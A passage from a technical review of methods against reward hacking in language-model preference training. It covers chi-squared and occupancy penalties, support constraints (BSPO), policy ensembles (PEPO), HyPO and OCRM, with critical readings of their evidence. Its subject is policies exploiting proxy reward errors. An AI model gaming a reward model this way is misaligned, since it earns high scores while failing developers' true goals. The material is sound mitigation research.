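where χ² is the chi-squared divergence without the factor ½. A developer who maximises the right-hand side subtracts σ_proxy · √(1 − r²) · √χ² from the proxy reward. The penalty is therefore smaller when the proxy is better, and it disappears when the correlation is perfect.

In the toy case, the learned score and the true reward have a correlation of 0.65, although they disagree on only one response in a thousand. Maximising the bound gives a policy that answers A 97.7% of the time and C 2.3%, for a true reward of 0.977. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.062 over the reference model, and the actual gain is 0.077. This result is better than any in the earlier table, but only because the calculation uses the exact correlation. A developer who estimated it from 500 of the reference model's responses would have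 a 61% chance of seeing no C. The scores would then match the true rewards on every sampled response, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. Bounds of this kind still have the problem they are meant to solve, because the correlation depends on rare responses that the data leave out.

### Penalising the states a policy reaches

When a policy acts many times in a row, Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far its occupancy measure, which describes the situations and actions it encounters over time, diverges from that of the reference policy. A penalty on the choice of action alone can miss a slow drift. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy stayed close to it at each step but brought the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions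 alone can guarantee a lower limit on true reward.

This divergence can't be calculated exactly in a large environment, so a second network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, estimates it. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
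|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

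In the pandemic and glucose simulators, changing what the penalty covers mattered more than changing the divergence. When a language model writes one response to a prompt, no later situation depends on its answer, so the two kinds of penalty are the same, leaving only the choice of divergence. In the language-model experiment, chi-squared led KL by only 0.13, which is not a clear win because the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared results varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and depended less on the penalty strength. The experiment also treated a larger reward model as the true reward and used it to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer with a fixed dataset could not do.

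The difference between actions and situations matters more for models that hold long conversations or use tools, as the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment illustrates.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how low the true reward could be if all one knows is its correlation with the proxy. They consider every reward function with correlation r and a given mean and variance under the reference policy, and train the policy against the worst of them. With G now measured in standard deviations of the proxy, the worst-case change in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is

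r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

The term G² is the main difference from the earlier bound. Part of the policy's shift makes responses more likely in proportion to their proxy scores. The known correlation determines how that part affects the true reward, so an adversary can exploit only the rest of the shift. χ² − G² measures its size.

In the toy case, the best policy under this objective answers A 98.9% of the time and C 1.1%. Its true reward is 0.989, compared with 0.977 under the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. All of the policy's shift follows the proxy, so the guaranteed gain and the actual gain are both 0.089. The calculation again uses the exact correlation. If the developer set r to 1, the penalty would vanish here too, and the policy would always answer C.

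A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time in the traffic simulator. This rules out many of the worst cases, and the weights of the worst remaining reward show which features the policy is most exposed to. In tests on five environments, both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected, since both optimise worst-case return. Both also had higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the approach tolerates a wrong guess about r.

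## Limits set by token support and by agreement between models

The KL and chi-squared penalties both apply when a policy changes the probability of a response, even if the dataset contains good evidence that the change is an improvement. Two other kinds of limit are meant to allow such changes. One rules out only tokens that the dataset's writers would hardly ever have used. The other involves training several models on different parts of the data and following them only where they agree.

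### Matching a distribution and staying within its support

Matching a distribution requires a policy to reproduce its proportions, whereas staying within the support only requires avoiding responses that have negligible probability under the distribution. The two requirements differ most when the best answer is rare. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses and the reference model matches the dataset exactly.

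| Response | Share of the dataset | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0.0001% | 0 | 3 |

In 1,000 labelled pairs, the excellent answer appears about 100 times, which is enough to score it fairly accurately. The gibberish almost certainly never appears, so its score is an extrapolation. Under a KL penalty, a large β keeps the excellent answer rare, while a small β makes the policy produce mostly gibberish. The best compromise, near β = 0.23, gives the excellent answer 36% of the time and raises the true reward from 0.40 to 0.65. If the developer instead bans every response rarer than one in a thousand and puts no penalty on the rest, the best policy always gives the excellent answer and gets a reward of 1.

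The combined chi-squared and KL penalty would also get close to 1 here, for example at β = 0.01, because it limits extreme probability ratios much more strongly. But those ratios multiply across tokens, so in long responses the penalty also limits ordinary changes.

Limiting support is an idea from offline reinforcement learning, where the *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the dataset. Estimates of an action's value are unreliable when the action is missing from the dataset, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025) fit a reward model to preferences and then optimise only over actions that the dataset supports. They argue that unsupported actions cause reward hacking and make learning harder,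 but their tests were in simulated robot control.

*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) argues against matching for language models. Wang and Ge fine-tuned a model to answer hotel reviews, and they argue that DPO's KL constraint keeps the policy close to mediocre replies in the historical data. They replaced it with a support constraint based on density estimation. Their full method had a win rate of 71.8% in human assessments, but it also changed the prompts, how they built preference pairs, and the training order, so the figure does not measure the effect of the support constraint alone.

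### One network for scores and support

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the limit to each token, using a method called Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). BSPO's reward model, ScoreLM, outputs a score and keeps the language model's next-token output. ScoreLM's loss is the usual reward-model loss plus 0.01 times the SFT loss on the dataset's tokens. At three model sizes, it ranked test pairs about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. Because ScoreLM learns the dataset's next-token distribution, BSPO does not require the reference model to have written the data.

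b(a | s) is the probability that ScoreLM gives to token a after text s. In the theory, a token is *supported* if this probability is above zero. A softmax never outputs zero, so the training code uses a threshold of 0.0001 instead. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. Because the threshold applies to each token, it avoids the problem that total probability and perplexity have with long answers.

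BSPO then changes how training values each token. The value Q(s, a) is the average final score the policy would get if it added token a to text s and continued as usual. Reinforcement learning estimates these values with the Bellman operator, which works out a token's value from the values of the tokens that could follow it. The modified operator is

T Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if b(a | s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise.

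Here s′ is the text after token a is added, a′ is the policy's next token, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The reward r(s, a) from the reward model is zero until the last token. In theory Q_min is r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. Dai and colleagues set it to −15 in their main experiments, and values from −10 to −25 gave similar results.

Suppose the policy uses an ordinary token with a score of 2 90% of the time, and an unsupported token with an inflated score of 8 the other 10%. Ignoring the discount, the usual operator gives the preceding text a value of 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 8 = 2.6. The modified operator replaces the 8 with −15, which lowers the value to 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 15 = 0.3. Training then discourages both the unsupported token and the earlier tokens leading to it. Once the policy stops using the unsupported token, both operators give a value of 2.

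Dai and colleagues prove that repeated use of the operator converges to a single set of values, since each application shrinks any error by at least a factor of γ. A policy that always picks the highest-valued token then uses only supported tokens, and its learned score rises every round until it is the highest of any policy restricted to those tokens. Unlike the coverage guarantees, the theorem doesn't limit the loss of true reward, so the claim that supported responses are safe rests on experiments. The proof also assumes exact values, whereas the code estimates them with a network and updates the policy with PPO.

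### Results of training

The main experiments used a gold reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model, based on Llama3-8B, relabelled 30,000 examples from UltraFeedback. Dai and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised Alpaca-7B against each proxy.

BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and its gold score kept rising along with the proxy score. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including PPO with and without a KL penalty and two ensembles of reward models. When the older methods overoptimised, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply, but under BSPO it stayed low. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where KL-penalised runs had already begun to decline. It still did best when 15% of the proxy's training labels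 were wrong.

Another test used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback's original labels, and GPT-4o compared the trained policies with the starting model. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

This is better evidence than the gold scores because the judge is less closely related to the reward model. But the PPO run had no KL penalty, so the table leaves out the most common way of restraining a policy.

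### Does an unlikely token mark an unreliable score?

To test this assumption, Dai and colleagues collected the policy's responses during three ordinary PPO runs, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. In the run they feature, the two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was smaller in the other two runs, at 74.8% against 59.0% and 71.6% against 62.3%. The proxy was therefore more reliable on supported responses, but it still misjudged about a quarter of those pairs.

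Some of the gap may have other causes. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy could already have learned to exploit the proxy's errors. They were also probably longer, since PPO's responses grew towards the maximum length and a long response has more chances to contain a rare token. If the tokens below the threshold had a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, about 10% of 100-token responses and 39% of 500-token responses from the dataset's own distribution would count as unsupported.

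A rare token is often harmless. If nearly every answer in the dataset says to take a tablet "with food", the word "alongside" might fall below the threshold there. The advice would be just as good, and the reward model would probably score it correctly, but BSPO would give that token the lowest possible value. The loss is greater when the rare token begins a better answer, such as a technical term that the dataset's writers did not use. Arora and colleagues' sentiment classifier also made reliable predictions on unlikely text, losing no accuracy on reviews that perplexity marked as unfamiliar.

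Bad responses can also consist entirely of supported tokens. An extra zero in "400 mg" could make a safe dose dangerous, and that zero may well have a probability above one in 10,000. A repeated phrase becomes easier to predict with each copy, so a policy that repeats itself would probably pass too. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, also passes at every position, but its total probability is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ and its perplexity is 100, so it is unlikely to resemble anything in the dataset.

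The threshold doesn't depend on how many labels there are, either. In the earlier toy case, the reference model gave response C a probability of 0.001, ten times BSPO's threshold. If C were a single token, BSPO would accept its score of 10, and the best supported policy would always produce C. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that the reward model may not be able to score any response to an unfamiliar prompt reliably.

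### Agreement between policies trained on different data

Barla and colleagues' method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), avoids both the threshold and the density estimate. It favours responses to which several separately trained policies all assign high probability. The developer splits the preference pairs into L disjoint subsets and trains a policy on each. All the policies share one frozen language model, and each has its own *adapter*, a small set of added weights equal to about 0.5% to 1.5% of the model. The loss is −log σ(βm + λ), where m is the DPO margin and λ is a small positive number, so each policy needs a slightly smaller margin to fit the same labels.

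The combined policy is

π_out(y | x) ∝ min over ℓ of [ π_ℓ(y | x) · e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)) ].

Comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so we put the policies on a common scale using ζ_ℓ(x), the average of log(π_ℓ/π_ref) over the responses to that prompt in the other subsets. The formula comes from the KL-penalised objective, under which each policy implies a reward of β log(π_ℓ/π_ref) − βζ_ℓ(x). If we take the lowest of these rewards for each response and substitute it for r in the exact solution π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, π_ref cancels and leaves min_ℓ [π_ℓ · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x))]/Z.

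Suppose C wins its only comparison by luck and this pair falls in the second of three subsets. The table uses made-up probabilities and ignores ζ.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Policy 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Policy 3 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Minimum, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

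Averaging would still give C almost a quarter of the probability, while taking the minimum gives it 5%. Importance sampling, SquaredPO and GANPO lack this protection against a lucky label.

Rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute, but *rejection sampling* avoids the sum. The code draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. If it draws from policy 2, it always accepts A but accepts C only 0.02/0.65 = 3% of the time. The overall chance of acceptance is the sum of the minima, here 0.37, so the code needs 2.7 draws on average. It needs more when the policies agree less. Barla and colleagues suggest having the model answer "I do not know" when no draw succeeds within a set number of attempts. Cohen and colleagues, whose pessimistic reference also uses the lowest probability,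 have the system ask a person instead.

A faster version takes the minimum for each next token and rescales over the vocabulary, which gives a different distribution from taking the minimum over whole responses. If one policy gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both give the whole response 0.09, but the token minima multiply to 0.01. Rescaling has the opposite effect where the policies share almost no probability, because it scales up the little they share until it sums to one. The model then continues generating where the rejection sampler would probably have discarded the response.

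### A guarantee for small tables

Barla and colleagues prove that, with N comparisons, PEPO's shortfall from any comparator policy is at most

√( C* · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N ),

up to logarithmic and other minor factors, with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is the comparator's coverage coefficient under the true data distribution, R is the largest reward, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses. The developer does not need to know the data distribution or C*.

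The proof covers only the tabular case, in which every response to every prompt has its own adjustable probability. The bound is useless for a language model because the model has so many possible responses. Barla and colleagues say it is an open question whether a guarantee can be proved for general policies without knowing the data distribution.

The theorem also requires far more policies than anyone is likely to train. The number of policies, L, must be at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|²/δ), which is 32 for a single prompt with 20 responses and δ = 0.05. In the paper's simulation with 20 responses, PEPO performed best with three policies, and using more slowed learning. With three policies, the chance that all of them overestimate how often one given response beats another can be up to 42% under the proof's bound, so the pessimism behind the guarantee is much weaker in practice.

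A simulation with three responses shows the benefit of not relying on the reference model. The best response made up 93% of the data, but the reference model gave it a probability of 0.025%. χPO treated that response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response, while PEPO chose the best one.

### From 7 to 34 billion parameters

The language-model tests used UltraFeedback, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell substantially. The win rate of the token-level version of PEPO rose and then levelled off when it used three policies for Llama-3.1-8B and two for Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. Using more policies made the two 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy had less data. The table shows win rates in percent at each method's best epoch.

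| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

Barla and colleagues report that PEPO also performs well on Yi-34B. All runs used a single random seed. PEPO's slower decline may come partly from less training. Each of its three policies trains on a third of the data, so at the same batch size, three epochs give it only as many updates as DPO gets in one. Comparing the two methods after equal numbers of updates would show how much of the stability comes from taking the minimum.

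Splitting the data makes training faster if each policy has its own processor. An epoch for the Llama model took 3.61 hours with one policy and 0.90 hours with four. Generation takes more computation, however, because every policy has to process every token. On one A100 processor, answering and scoring AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts took about 1.25 hours with the token-level version. Exact rejection sampling took about 80 hours, because after several epochs the policies agreed so little that the code often reached its limit of around 16 attempts per answer. A milder rule, which replaces the minimum with the average minus a tenth of the standard deviation, needed about 1.2 attempts per answer and 4 hours in total.

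PEPO also does not produce a single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of training but cannot supply the starting model for another stage.

### Ensembles of reward models and the errors they share

An older approach applies the same idea to reward-model scores. Dai and colleagues tested two versions from earlier work, each with four reward models. *Worst-case optimisation* gives each response the lowest of its four scores. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* gives it the average of the four scores minus λ times their variance. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty.

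Suppose all four models score A at 1, and they score C at 10, 1, 0 and −1. C has the higher average, 2.5. But its lowest score is −1, and its variance is 19.25, so with λ = 0.1 its uncertainty-weighted score is 2.5 − 0.1 · 19.25 = 0.58. Both are below A's 1, so both rules rank A higher. Neither rule helps when the models all make the same mistake. If they score C at 10, 9.5, 9.5 and 9, its lowest score is 9 and its variance is close to zero, so both rules rank C higher.

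Dai and colleagues think this is why their ensembles continued to overoptimise. Their four models had the same architecture and data and differed only in the random seed. In the GPT-4o test, the worst-case ensemble held its quality roughly steady while plain PPO declined, so an ensemble can help even when it does not remove the problem. However, an ensemble also lowers scores on ordinary responses whenever its members disagree, which BSPO does not do.

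Reward-model ensembles require more computation during training but produce a single policy that generates at normal speed. They are also more exposed to shared errors than PEPO is, because reinforcement learning keeps generating responses and reinforcing those with high scores, so it can find responses that every reward model overrates. PEPO trains its policies only on the fixed pairs and does not search for responses that all of them overrate.

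PEPO's disjoint subsets keep one misleading label from affecting every policy, but a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, such as a preference for longer answers, can still affect them all. The shared frozen model may also cause the policies to make similar errors. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose because of how the model represents those words. Three adapters on that model, each trained on different pairs of this kind, could all raise the probability of "Yes", which would also raise the minimum of the three probabilities.

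## Sampling from the model while the human labels stay fixed

A developer can sample new responses from the model even when the set of human labels is fixed. Reinforcement learning against a reward model samples them throughout training, while DPO and PEPO train only on responses already in the dataset. Responses from the current policy are *on-policy* data, and all other responses are *off-policy*.

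Unlabelled samples are enough to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not to determine whether its responses are good. A reward model fitted to the old comparisons can score the samples, but the scores add no evidence about human preferences. A judge model trained on other data adds evidence about other people's preferences.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that unlabelled samples can still improve the guarantee. They use the largest ratio of a policy's probability to the reference model's over all responses, instead of the average coverage coefficient. *Global coverage* limits this ratio for every possible policy. A softmax model always meets this condition when responses have a maximum length, but the limit on the ratio is at least 10⁴⁷⁰ for 100-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000.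 *Local coverage* limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses three responses. Suppose the reference model writes A and B but never C, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both A and B. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the error doesn't change the DPO loss. With β = 0.1, however, A and B each get e^(−0.1/0.1), or 37%, of the probability they should have, and the remaining 63% goes to C. The KL divergence is then infinite because the reference model gives C zero probability. If it gave C a probability of one in a million, and A and B were equally good, the KL would be about 8 nats.

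Earlier counterexamples assumed either large errors in the learned reward or labels that always agree, but this one assumes neither. A similar result holds for IPO. Both results show that accurate learning on the dataset doesn't rule out a bad policy, but they don't show that training will produce one.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a built-in limit if the learned scores lie between −R′ and R′. The reference model pays no penalty and scores at least −R′ on average. The best penalised policy must do at least as well, and its average score is at most R′, so

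KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

Local coverage within this distance is then enough. The policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest ratio allowed there times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. The corresponding bound for DPO contains the global ratio.

The local condition can still be very weak. In the toy case, the scores run from 0 to 10, so the KL limit at β = 1 is 10 nats. A policy that always answers C has a KL of 6.9 nats, well within that limit. At β = 4 the limit is 2.5 nats, which still allows a policy that answers C 46% of the time, 460 times as often as the reference model does. Song and colleagues recognise that a bounded KL can allow exponentially large ratios. They conjecture that the KL penalty cannot give a useful guarantee when the data cover only the best policy, the case the chi-squared methods address.

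Their comparison also limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards. If the reward model gave C an arbitrarily high score, reinforcement learning would fail too. They defend this difference on practical grounds, since developers routinely clip or normalise reward-model scores and DPO has no equally natural limit.

### Adding unlabelled samples to DPO

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, minimises

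DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the code computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then samples responses from the policy to prompts in the dataset, and multiplies log π(y | x) by the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, treating the log-ratio as a constant. On average, this gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL, as putting k1 in the reward does. HyPO needs no reward model, value network or new labels, but it must generate text during training.

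In the earlier example with one labelled pair, the DPO loss was 0.162 for both the policy that shifts probability from B to A and the one that shifts it from A and B to C. With λ = 0.1, their losses become 0.167 and 0.752. The policy that abandons A and B had the lowest DPO loss, but its loss is now 0.688, barely below the reference model's 0.693.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, training each for one epoch. They measured win rates using GPT-4 as the judge and averaged the figures over three runs.

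| Parameters | Method | Win rate (%) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The win-rate gain is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. HyPO also kept the KL lower over five epochs. But a KL of 27 to 49 nats from the reference model is still large, far outside the range where Pinsker's inequality gives a useful bound.

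On general instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. Song and colleagues note that PPO still achieves higher win rates on summaries, so their theory may not explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

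HyPO's penalty also applies to useful and harmful departures from the reference model alike. Song and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend linearly on known features, DPO can correctly raise the probability of an excellent response missing from the dataset while lowering that of every response in it. Suppose three responses have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, the reference model writes each equally often, and the dataset compares only the first two. If the trained policy's logits are twice the qualities, the responses get probabilities of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, so the best one gains although nobody judged it. The same process had a harmful result when Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never" and "Yes" became more likely. Unlabelled samples would reveal both shifts, and a KL penalty would resist them.

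### Refitting the reward model on the old labels

HyPO uses new samples to restrain the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead adjusts the reward model as the policy changes. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so fitting it means accepting errors on some responses to reduce errors on others. The ordinary loss makes this trade-off based on the starting model's responses. Once the policy produces different text, other reward-model parameters would be more accurate, and even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses would not remove the mismatch.

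Their method, OCRM, multiplies each old pair's loss by the same importance weight that Nguyen and colleagues apply to the DPO loss,

w = π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x) / (π₁(y_w | x) · π₁(y_l | x)),

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the model that generated the pairs. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write then count for more. The probability that a judge prefers one response to the other appears in both distributions and cancels, so the old labels remain valid.

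In a small test, the responses were points on a plane and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then dropped. Refitting the reward model with the weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

For long texts, the weights vary too much to use directly. If a policy differs from the starting model by 0.01 nats per token, the average squared weight for a pair of 200-token responses is roughly 2,700. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 278,496 pairs in the language-model experiments would be equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted pairs. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

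Weights also can't supply missing evidence. Suppose the toy policy answers C 90% of the time, and C appears in one of the 500 labelled pairs. That pair would get about 95% of the total weight, so if C won its comparison by luck, refitting would make the reward model match that misleading label more closely. If C appeared in no pair, there would be nothing to reweight. Importance weighting corrects a reward model that is too simple, but C's score is wrong because there is too little data on C.

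Ackermann and colleagues reduce the variance by raising each weight to the power η = 0.001, so a weight of one million becomes 1.014 and a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes 0.90. After each refit, they also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the reward model should now be more accurate on that policy's responses. The next table gives percentage win rates against reference responses, as judged by a large reward model. OCRM refitted its reward model twice.

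| Task | Starting policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Short instructions | Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Short instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

OCRM wins in every row, though by a much smaller margin on instructions. It also won when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, scoring 70.4% against 57.0% for PPO. The refits raised the total training time only from 549 to 653 minutes.

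However, most of the gain seems to come from moving the KL reference. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The last increase of about four points could come from the weights, from retraining the reward model even without them, or from PPO's value network, which is reset at the same time.

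Their tests of η give little evidence either way. Win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, with no clear trend. Their comparisons don't include a full run with η = 0, which would isolate the effect of the weights by weighting every pair equally. The evidence for weighting is therefore strong in the small simulation, which used the raw weights, but weak for language models.

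RLP-SPG trains the reward model on new samples with invented labels. For each prompt, it groups ten of the policy's responses by meaning and marks one from the largest group as preferred. Ackermann and colleagues' implementation did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons. A common answer isn't necessarily good, and a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model might give the same bad answer most of the time.

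OCRM also requires π₁'s probability for every labelled response, which outsiders can't compute for a dataset such as UltraFeedback.

### When the model's own responses make worse training pairs

A developer can also have the model write new pairs of responses, label them with another model, and train on them with DPO. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared such pairs with the existing responses in UltraFeedback. They labelled both sets with PairRM, a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, replacing the original labels. The experiment therefore tests which responses to compare when a judge model is available.

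They trained three models for two rounds, using either dataset pairs or the model's own pairs in each round. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the checkpoint's responses to those in the dataset.

| Model | Earlier round | Before | After dataset pairs | After own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
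| Llama-3-8B | None | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dataset pairs | 27.7 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 66 |
| Llama-3-8B | Own pairs | 34.0 | 36.4 | 44.5 | 69 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40 |
| Zephyr-7B | Dataset pairs | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66 |
| Zephyr-7B | Own pairs | 13.7 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 58 |
| Phi-2 | None | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23 |
| Phi-2 | Dataset pairs | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 25 |
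| Phi-2 | Own pairs | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 23 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses, while Phi-2 always gained more from the dataset's. Zephyr did best when trained on dataset pairs first and then on its own. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, a weak model rarely writes a good answer, so it learns little from comparing its own attempts and needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, a stronger model benefits more from comparisons among high-quality responses.

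To separate the effect of quality from that of authorship, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. Starting from the original checkpoint, Zephyr reached 13.5%, about the same as with its own pairs. Starting after a round of training on dataset pairs, it reached 29.3%, which was between its results with dataset pairs and with its own pairs. So authorship can't be the whole explanation, but this test changes quality and variety together.

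The last column suggests a simple rule of training on the dataset's responses if the judge prefers them and on the model's own responses otherwise. This rule picked the better option at eight of the nine checkpoints above, failing only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. It also picked the better option at all six checkpoints of two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. The combined result of 14 out of 15 is less impressive than it looks, because many of the differences for the weaker models are below two points and Sun and colleagues give no error bars.

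The result can also depend on the loss. With SLiC, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on its own pairs after dataset pairs, although the same sequence worked well with DPO. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the source of the pairs as a setting to tune. For general chat data, it tries the dataset's pairs, the best and worst of six model-written responses, and two random responses from the six, each with and without SFT on the chosen responses first.

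With only a fixed set of human labels, the judge would have to be a reward model fitted to those labels. Its scores would be least reliable for the new responses that differ most from the dataset, so the rule could favour responses that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

### Does a conservative start make hacking worse?

Developers often run DPO on fixed pairs first and reinforcement learning against a reward model afterwards. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a strong penalty in the first stage makes the second less safe, even though the policy starts closer to familiar text. They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback with DPO at three values of β, then trained each resulting model on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The learned score was the average of the scores from three smaller reward models, and true performance was the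 share of correct answers.

They divide the learned score and the accuracy by the size of their starting values and define the gap as the scaled score minus the scaled accuracy. They measure damage from reward hacking by adding up the gap over training wherever it is positive. This total was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation on three points, with p < 0.05. But chance alone would put three values in increasing order one time in six, so no rank test on three points can reach p < 0.05. They also derive an optimal β of 1.08 by fitting a curve with three free parameters to the three points, and they acknowledge that such a fit is exact by construction.

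The comparison also changes both the starting policy and the strength of the second-stage penalty. That penalty is proportional to the β from the first stage, divided by a measure of how far the policy has already moved. For the same movement, the penalty is therefore 7.7 times as strong for the policy with the highest β as for the one with the lowest. A stronger penalty would normally reduce hacking, but it could also keep accuracy from improving, which would widen the gap. The experiment can't separate the effect of the starting policy from either of these effects of the penalty.

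The reported entropies don't support the proposed explanation, which is that a high β lowers the policy's entropy and so narrows its responses to a range that the reward models judge unreliably. The three DPO checkpoints had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. During the second stage, the high-β policy's entropy rose slightly and the low-β policy's fell, but under this explanation the high-β policy should have lost the most. The formula given for entropy also averages over the words of the prompt, so it doesn't directly measure how varied the answers are.

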